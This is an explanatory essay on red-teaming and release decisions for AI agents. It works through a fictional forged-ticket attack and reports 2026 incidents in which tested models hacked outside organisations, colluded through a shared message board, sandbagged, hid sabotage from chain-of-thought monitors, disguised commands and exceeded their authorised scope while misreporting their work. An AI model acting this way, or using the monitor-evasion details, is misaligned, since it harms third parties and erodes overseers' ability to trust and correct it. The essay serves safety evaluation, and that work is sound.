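Cedar, another invented company, is about to release an AI agent that manages other companies' servers. The agent reads support tickets and carries out the requests in them. Before the round, Cedar wrote down a release gate, a condition for releasing the agent. It will hold the release if an outsider has a better than even chance of getting an administrator account at a customer within 20 attempts.

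One of the three evaluators reports that the agent created an administrator account in 6 of her 50 attempts when a forged ticket claimed to come from a manager. The other two evaluators run the same ticket and get 5 of 50 and 7 of 50, so the flaw is real and the pooled rate is 12%. The number of attempts matters because someone who tried the ticket only five times would have a 53% chance of never seeing the flaw and dismissing the report.

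Each evaluator then rates the flaw's severity independently. Two call it tolerable, because only employees can file tickets at the companies they know, and a malicious employee has easier ways to do harm. The third rates it release-blocking, because she has seen small companies turn every email to the help desk into a ticket.

Cedar compares the finding with its gate. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 forged tickets will work is 1 − 0.88²⁰, or 92%. That is far above the limit, but the gate covers only outsiders, so Cedar needs to know whether they can file tickets. It asks 100 trial customers and learns that 31 accept tickets by email, which outsiders can send, so the release has to wait.

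The builders change the agent so that it asks a person before creating an administrator account. The evaluator who found the flaw does the retest, because she knows the attack best and left some of her attack tickets out of her report. The tickets in the report now fail every time. The ones she held back work twice in 100 attempts, by getting the agent to mistake a line in the ticket for the person's approval. At that rate, an outsider with 20 attempts has a 33% chance of succeeding at least once, so Cedar now meets its gate.

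The evaluators' report has to describe the remaining risk in terms the release committee can use. "Residual risk is low" would leave out that about three in ten customers accept tickets by email, and that an outsider has a one in three chance of getting in at those customers. The committee decides to release the agent with account creation switched off for customers who accept tickets by email. The third evaluator would switch it off for everyone, because customers change their settings without telling Cedar. She writes a page explaining this, and the committee files it with the decision and its own reply.

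If a break-in happens in March, the board can see who warned of it and how the committee responded. After several releases, the company also knows whose warnings tend to be right.

### The same finding under other gates

Cedar's evaluators split two to one before the repair. Other gates would have handled that split differently.

| Release gate | What happens to the unrepaired agent |
|---|---|
| A majority of evaluators must call the flaw blocking | Cedar releases it |
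| Any one evaluator can block | Cedar waits until the builders fix the flaw or the third evaluator changes her rating |
| Evaluators advise and the chief executive decides | The chief executive can release it the same day |
| A written criterion about outsiders and 20 attempts | Cedar waits until it knows who can file tickets, then holds the release |
| Any one evaluator can hold, and a board committee can lift the hold in writing | Cedar waits unless the committee signs its reasons for going ahead |

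Majority rule would have overruled the only evaluator who knew how small companies handle email. The other two were careful but lacked one fact. Letting any one evaluator block the release would have caught the flaw, but that rule causes more false alarms and leaves the company unable to release the model if an evaluator is wrong and won't change their mind.

The written criterion worked well here because it replaced an argument about how bad the flaw was with a question Cedar could answer by asking its customers. It would have been useless if Cedar had never thought about outsiders. A company can cover both situations by writing criteria for the harms it foresees and letting any evaluator place a hold for the ones it doesn't. Only someone who isn't responsible for the launch date should be able to lift that hold, and only in writing.

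### Who decides at three companies

None of the three leading developers is known to give a red-team evaluator a veto. Their published rules mostly cover who receives the evidence and who decides whether to release a model.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the evidence | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer | Company safety councils |
| Who makes the final decision | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy | Unclear |
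| Who can overrule it | Board | No outside veto among the logged changes of 2026 | Unclear |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the release decision most explicitly. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that this framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

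At OpenAI, red-team findings inform an advisory group's recommendation, which leadership may reject. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (summer 2026, with evidence up to 3 June) recommends removing leadership's ability to override the group. The argument for this change is that the chief executive has more to gain from a launch than anyone else in the process. The argument against it is that an advisory group can also be wrong, and that a company needs one person who answers for the decision.

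The recommendation doesn't go far enough on its own. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. A chief executive who lost the power to override could still replace the people who disagreed. If the board appointed the group and heard its objections directly, the chief executive could still make the decision but would find it harder to ignore bad news. The framework requires OpenAI to document the group's decisions and reasoning but has no explicit rule for recording dissent within the group.

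Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, made the final release decision. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February 2026. Since April, the trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. These reports cover risk across all of Anthropic's deployed models, so an outside review may come after a model is released.

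One of Anthropic's safety goals called for an alignment audit, which checks a model's behaviour for unwanted tendencies. For new internal deployments, Anthropic stated that the officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary use before the audit is complete. The company then had to finish the audit and seek another approval within a reasonable time, and it was to examine these decisions in its Risk Reports. Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October 2026 and didn't say in its explanation whether the practice continues.

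There is a reasonable argument for using a model internally before all the tests are done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw failures that the pre-deployment tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring. Before restoring limited access, it replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

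That case supports limited use by a few people under close monitoring, but it is a poor argument for making early access the default, because a model can do damage before launch. OpenAI later became stricter with GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added alignment evaluations that could block internal use, and it also restricted deployment for an initial period. In a later policy statement, OpenAI called this a mandatory gate before broader internal deployment.

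Under Google DeepMind's framework, company councils such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body can halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. An evaluator at the company with a serious finding could not tell from the public documents who must approve the release.

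### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released one Astra model and shelved the next. Both decisions followed adverse findings.

A few days of internal evaluations in August first raised concerns about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said that because of these results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability, the higher of the framework's two danger levels. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited this evidence and the Hugging Face break-in as the reasons for urgent work on safeguards. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet its new controls.

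OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level by the time it published *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026. In tests led by experts, Astra took over a computer through a previously unknown route when the computer's browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

In response to these findings, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development, trained it to refuse more harmful requests, and checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer worked. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers at first. The rest of the model became generally available on 3 September.

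OpenAI had fixed the Critical threshold for this gate beforehand, but not the standard for safeguards. The two conditions that define the Critical level in *Path to Astra* are almost word for word those of the 2025 framework, so OpenAI didn't move that threshold after seeing the results. The 2025 framework also required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but didn't define them. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI settled on them while it was working on Astra, and then judged for itself that they were sufficient. It announced that judgement two days before the launch, while a new wave of red teaming was still under way. *Path to Astra* doesn't mention what the Safety Advisory Group recommended.

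After one adverse finding, OpenAI disclosed the problem and added monitoring instead of delaying the release. OpenAI reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI released it with extra monitoring whenever it uses tools. But those monitors read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, so they partly depend on evidence that had become less reliable. In OpenAI's defence, the evasion appeared mainly when testers asked for it, and in other tests Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules.

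The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated networks before public release, without OpenAI's standard safeguards. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which the institute tested less. Astra sometimes continued after being told that anything not listed was out of scope. The institute cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

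OpenAI's own test had used traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs in one version of the test, and Astra never did. A committee that saw only this result would have concluded that Astra stayed within its limits better than its predecessor, the opposite of what it would have concluded from the institute's result alone. The tests differed enough that both results may be accurate, which is the strongest practical argument in this case for letting evaluators choose their own methods. The institute's results became public on 28 September, 25 days after the launch. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI had them when it decided to release the model, or what it made of them.

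Also on 28 September, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. The public account comes mainly from a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, which Reuters and others relayed. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model would carry on without asking permission and use outside tools when that was unsafe.

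The same model had become less "lazy", or less likely to give up on a hard task. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI will investigate what caused the regression and keep refining the underlying model.

The findings clearly affected both decisions. One explanation for the different outcomes is that a company can restrict a dangerous ability to trusted users, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber features. It can't do that so easily with a model that misreports its own work, because every user relies on those reports. The circumstances also differed. OpenAI had less to lose by shelving an update because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and it had just paused training after another agent got around its network restrictions. Outsiders can't tell how much each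 reason counted, because OpenAI hasn't published the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, who made the decision, or whether red teamers or automated tests found the problems.

### What the law requires

As of October 2026, European Union law came closest to requiring a red-team round. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply, and the code links this testing to the release decision. Signatories define in advance which risks they will accept, proceed only if the model's risks are within those limits, and send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission can fine providers and, if necessary, order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

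OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with the code and with California's law. If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company writes down why, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification may stop holding. Listing those conditions would be useful in any release decision, because the people monitoring the model would know when to reopen the decision. Cedar's version might read "reconsider if a customer without email tickets starts accepting them".

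California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report with each new model on their assessments of catastrophic risk and any role outside evaluators played. The act doesn't require a round of red teaming or the use of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments brought the act closer to California's model of published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois will require independent compliance audits from 2028.

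These state laws make gates more binding, but they also give companies a reason to write vaguer ones. A developer whose framework promises little can easily pass an audit against it, and regulators have less to enforce when a gate is vague. Requiring minimum content for each gate, such as a named decision-maker and a measurable condition, would reduce that problem.

### Binding gates and how to change them

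A binding gate is meant to protect the release decision from the pressures just before a launch. By then the company has scheduled the announcement and promised the model to customers. The losses from a delay are obvious, while the harm from releasing is uncertain and may fall on strangers. An evaluator who finds something serious at that point has to persuade people with more power to delay the release. With a gate, the company has already agreed what would block a release, so the evaluator only has to show that the condition is met.

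A good release gate also specifies what happens when nobody is sure. OpenAI adopted such a rule for its internal monitoring, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, they halt the process immediately. Such a rule also has to work in practice. Mint reports that when an agent got around its network restrictions on 20 September, an alert came after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. The public account doesn't explain the delay.

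Critics of binding gates say that people set thresholds before they understand what they are measuring. Anthropic's experience supports them. Its first policy required evaluations every three months. Anthropic once finished them three days late because its teams were improving their methods, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The same policy called for a safety margin that the company's techniques couldn't estimate with confidence. By February 2026, Anthropic found that ruling out one threshold for automated AI research required more subjective judgement than it liked. Cedar's limit of a "better than even" chance was also a guess, and it allowed a flaw that would let in one in three determined outsiders.

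Supporters can reply that a company may change a gate if it records and justifies the change. Anthropic publishes old versions of its policy, marks many edits and lists cases where it fell short. OpenAI's framework allows weaker safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. To do this, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

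The reply is right, but a public record doesn't stop standards from slipping. When OpenAI introduced the exception for rivals' releases, Fortune (2025) recalled that the company had earlier promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and gave its reasons. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument "entirely unpersuasive", but OpenAI kept the change. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment. By summer 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally.

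A company that loosens a gate should apply the new version only to models it has not yet tested. Cedar could then decide that 20 attempts was too strict a test, but it couldn't use that decision to release the agent that had just failed. A tightened gate could take effect immediately. If a gate turns out to be plainly mistaken, the board could waive it for one release and publish its reasons.

### Safety cases

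As well as checking a gate's condition, the committee needs to see how all the evidence fits together. Developers can show this in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to deploy internally or release publicly.

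Cedar's safety case would begin with the claim that an outsider can't use the agent to take over a customer's servers. Three smaller claims would support it: the agent asks a person before creating an administrator account, Cedar has switched the feature off where outsiders can file tickets, and Cedar's monitors detect any new administrator account within an hour. The retest supports the first of these three, with a known exception of 2%. Nobody has tested the monitors. Cedar can see that gap by writing out the argument, but wouldn't see it in a list of repaired flaws.

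The *Preparedness Framework* uses a similar structure for misuse. OpenAI can argue that users can't get harmful help from the model, that monitors will catch them in time, or that the people with access won't misuse it. Red teamers supply evidence for the first two claims. The framework suggests measuring red teamers' success at jailbreaking the model against the resources they used, since an attack that takes an expert 11 hours is less worrying than one that takes a novice 11 minutes. It also suggests measuring how many harmful uses the monitors miss and how often they raise false alarms.

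A finding can also undermine several claims at once. Suppose a company relies on the model's refusals and a separate filter, each of which stops 90% of attacks. If they failed independently, only 1% would get through. But if a red teamer finds that rewriting requests as poetry defeats both, the company can't multiply the two failure rates, and close to 10% may get through. Evaluators should therefore test the safeguards together as well as separately.

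A safety case can go badly wrong when its writers assume their conclusion. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case had missed the dangers behind the accident, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

Evaluators can guard against this by attacking the argument as well as the model. They might identify the claim with the weakest evidence, then spend their remaining hours trying to disprove it. Anthropic has tried a version of this by testing its alignment arguments on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave. It published the results in its Risk Reports, but acknowledged in October 2026 that it had done less of this testing than it had intended.

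## What a round without serious findings does not show

Suppose all three evaluators report nothing serious about Cedar's next server agent. That shows the agent is safe to release only if the evaluators made enough attempts of the right kind on the system that customers will get. The agent must also have behaved as it will outside the test, and a round must be able to reveal the harms that matter. Any of these assumptions can be false even if all three evaluators did excellent work.

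### What 300 clean trials rule out

Say the evaluators sent the agent 300 comparable forged tickets and it resisted them all. If it has the same chance *p* of giving in each time, independently of the other times, it resists *n* tickets in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is close to a simple fraction:

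upper bound ≈ 3 / *n*

If 300 trials produce no serious findings, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such rounds would produce no serious findings. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and is unrelated to the number of evaluators.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate they allow | Failures at that rate in ten million uses |
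|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but the trials can't establish that. If the model fails once in 10,000 uses, a round of 300 trials would find no failures 97% of the time, yet ten million uses would produce about 1,000 failures.

When a round finds no failures, more evaluators lower the 95% upper bound on the failure rate only by adding trials. If three evaluators make 300 attempts each, the bound falls to 0.33%, and they would still miss a one-in-10,000 failure 91% of the time. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, which automated attacks can reach more cheaply than people can. Repeated prompts add less, because if the evaluators run 30 prompts ten times each and the result depends almost entirely on the prompt, they have closer to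 30 independent trials than 300.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs, which found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 300 runs would have had about a 1% chance of including any of the six. But all six took place in test environments from one partner, and four were runs of the same exercise, so someone who ran only that exercise would have seen a much higher rate. Failure rates depend on the mix of tasks, and customers' tasks will differ from those in the tests, so the rate they see may differ too.

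### Attackers after the release

The 3/*n* formula applies to trials that are a random sample of future use, and red-team attempts are not. Evaluators pick the prompts they think are most likely to work, so 300 failed attacks by experts are more reassuring than 300 ordinary requests that went well. But nobody can convert those failed attacks into a failure rate for customers, because customers don't choose their requests that way.

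Attackers also choose their prompts deliberately. After release they can see what the model refuses, vary the request and share whatever works. A prompt that no customer would type by chance can become the most common attack on the model within a day of someone posting it.

Evaluators with different methods will cover more of the attacks that exist at the time of the round, but they can't try attacks that people invent later. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, compare red teaming to acceptance testing in software and write that "no amount of pre-deployment testing can anticipate all potential issues". They call for monitoring and repeated evaluation after release. A bug bounty and the ability to switch off a feature within the hour also help.

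A staged release can also supply the random sample that a round lacks. Cedar could start with 100 customers and check a random 3,000 of their tickets. If it found no failures, it could properly apply the formula and put the failure rate below 0.1%. That estimate would hold as long as later customers and their attackers resembled the early ones.

### The tested system and the released system

A company can greatly change a model's behaviour by changing the software and instructions it runs with, without changing the model itself. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises the infrastructure around it during a hacking exercise. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions, neither of which the original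 exercise had used.

In this case the bare setup was the dangerous one, which is reassuring for ChatGPT's customers. It also means that a round without serious findings on the finished product provides very little evidence about the same model's safety in a research cluster, or when business customers write their own instructions.

Safeguards can also differ between groups of users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters Anthropic first deployed in May 2025 to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. An evaluator who attacked the public product during those eleven months could have reported accurately on the filters and still missed this gap.

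Customers may also use a system for much longer at a stretch than evaluators did. In one of Anthropic's six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking its assigned target, a fictional company. It then came across a real company with nearly the same name and broke into that one instead (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A test capped at 1,800 actions would have recorded nothing wrong. OpenAI similarly found that agents using an exceptionally large amount of reasoning drove most of the Hugging Face incident.

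Extra evaluators don't help with any of this if the developer gives them all the same checkpoint with the same settings and time limits. It helps more to compare the tested and released configurations line by line, and to decide beforehand which differences require a new test. To check the safeguards, someone can regularly try every route to the model, including the ones that staff and contractors use, with a harmless phrase that the filter should block. If the gap in Anthropic's filters was an oversight, this check would probably have exposed it within days.

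### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and badly otherwise, so it passes every round.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published by Apollo Research and OpenAI in September 2025, reports how often a model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental OpenAI training run. The researchers also found causal evidence that this awareness made models less likely to act covertly, and that a lack of it made them more likely to. The rates include only awareness that the model wrote down, so they may miss cases where it recognized a test without saying so.

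According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching.

In Anthropic's 2026 experiments, however, models behaved worse when they believed they were being tested. The company built simulated hacking exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted targets. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious software package or deceiving a person. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

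Anthropic found that the model's reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way in every harmful run. Mythos 5 described the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but dismissed the people and organisations as bots or actors. The exercises were simulations, so the models were right, and these runs can't show how often they would do the same to real targets. A release committee therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that a model always behaves better when tested.

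A model's statements about its situation are also poor evidence of what it would do if the situation changed. When Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a test, it repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation. Anthropic accepted this as the explanation for the attacks in July, but withdrew the claim in September after rerunning the model from points in the transcript with edited evidence about whether the internet was real. Clearer signs that it was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The model was also more likely to admit possible harm in answers that it had been told no outside observer would see.

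The same method gave a different result for Opus 4.7, whose reasoning acknowledged that its target was real. It acted against the target in about 69% of reruns. A record showing that the company had existed for years only lowered the rate to 67%, while a banner forbidding access lowered it to 23% and an explicit instruction from the operator lowered it to zero. The builders can use this result, because the model responded far more to a lack of permission than to signs that the target was real.

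Three evaluators are no better than one if the model can recognise all their tests as tests. Developers can make the tests harder to recognise. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a way to measure how easily test transcripts can be distinguished from real use, and an attempt to make them harder to distinguish by giving the automated tester resources from real deployments. If the developer gives them enough access, evaluators can also edit the evidence and rerun the model, as above, or examine its internal activations.

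Monitors need similar care, because a model's reasoning can mislead them. In that incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which included claims about a simulation, and about half when it could not.

### Harms that no single transcript contains

Evaluators mostly judge a model one transcript at a time, so they can miss harms that don't show up in any single transcript. Each of Cedar's agents might choose a sensible time to restart a server, but if 500 of them choose the same time, they could take down the data centre they share. An assistant that drafts every email well may, after two years, leave some of its users unable to write their own.

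Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook what emerges when models, users and their surroundings interact. They propose red teaming a system from the time a company first considers it until the company retires it. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) focus more on slow effects, such as changes in users' behaviour and in the workforce. They pair red teaming, which identifies failures, with field testing, which shows how far those failures occur in regular use.

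*Reality Check* is a position paper that rests largely on argument, but for harms between agents, the Hugging Face incident provides direct evidence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, on hacking exercises in July. One agent found it could leave messages in a service the agents used to install software, and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 others had joined in. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of those agents later attacked Hugging Face.

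The agents influenced one another's decisions. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's servers because nobody had authorised it, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on their shared board with a six-minute deadline. An evaluator testing that agent alone might have seen only the hesitation and counted it in the model's favour. Other agents read the board and refused to take part, so even testing a dozen copies separately could have given a reassuring result.

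Hiring a fourth or fifth evaluator will not show how copies of a model interact or how the model affects users over time if each evaluator still tests one copy at a time for two weeks. To test interactions, evaluators need exercises in which many copies share tools and storage and some copies pass on bad instructions. Measuring slow effects on users requires field studies and statistics on use after release, which no red-teaming round can replace.

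### When testing itself does harm

A model can cause harm while it is being tested. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations.

OpenAI ran its exercises without the safeguards in its products. Each task was to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a secret answer. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Wijk and colleagues note that some tasks were impossible by mistake. Most agents had already worked out the secret answer by cheating, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scoring program would check how they got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so they gained nothing from the attack.

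There were warnings before the break-in. OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during training, and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled an outage in July did not understand its significance, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

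A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open during Anthropic's exercises, so the models did not have to break out to get online, although the instructions stated that there was no internet access. One model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic found the first three incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Its first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which became known in August. Separately, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. After an initial scan of its own tests, METR (2026) wrote that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

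Adding evaluators can make this problem worse. Each one who builds a separate test environment creates another place where a powerful model runs with reduced safeguards, and another chance to leave a connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of organisations that run such tests:

- By default, the test runs in a sealed environment without internet access, and the evaluator checks the seal before every evaluation.
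- Before the real test, the model tries to escape under close human supervision, and the evaluator confirms that the task has a solution.
- The instructions list what is in and out of scope. They tell the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that it has no access.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes out of scope.

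These rules address the known causes. A small evaluator may struggle to afford them, so a developer that wants three independent evaluators might provide a secure environment and let each evaluator bring its own tests. The evaluators would then share any blind spots in that environment, but that is a reasonable tradeoff to avoid attacking third parties.

The evaluators' logs also need protection. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues assessed, agents disguised some of their commands, though only on a small scale. A log that the model can alter is weak evidence that a round was clean, so evaluators should record it on a machine the model can't reach.

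A model may recognise a closed network with a few fictional companies in it as a test. Connecting the network to the real internet makes the test more realistic but puts outsiders at risk. Anthropic accepts that the field still has to work out how to weigh realism against that risk. Until it does, simulated copies of real services seem the better choice for models without safeguards, even if some results are harder to interpret.

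A red-teaming rule tied to public launches would not have covered the research-only model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The first signs appeared during training, so even a red-teaming round before internal use would have missed them. Monitoring therefore has to start in training, and the first tests should be short, closely watched and limited to a few tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

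Outside investigators have had trouble finding the causes of such failures. OpenAI excluded the earlier training incidents from METR and Redwood Research's investigation. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, in which researchers could run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

### What a clean round is still worth

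Rounds are still useful, because a single attack that others can reproduce is enough to justify a delay or a repair, even if the overall failure rate is unknown. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its tests found, without having to prove that any other model was safe.

A clean round is evidence that a model has no serious flaw, but its strength depends on how likely the round was to catch one. If Cedar's committee starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and the round would catch it 70% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 7%. If the round would catch it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 18%. Planted flaws can help the committee estimate how likely the round was to catch a real one.

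Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluations are among the industry's best evidence about the safety of its models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research doubts that results reveal much outside the settings tested, but he still thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they aren't pursuing some long-term goal beyond it.

Developers often weaken the evidence from a round without serious findings by giving evaluators too little time. SecureBio agreed to five business days with GPT-6 Astra and got four, although the AEF-1 standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit the time it had. When evaluators drop tests for this reason, the absence of serious findings applies only to the tests they kept.

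Cedar could replace "three independent evaluators found nothing serious" with a more useful statement for its committee: "Three evaluators sent 900 forged tickets to the launch version, with all safeguards on, and none produced an administrator account. Nobody tested runs longer than a day or several agents working together." The committee could then release the agent to 100 customers, cap its runs at a day, and keep it from sharing storage with other agents until someone tests that.
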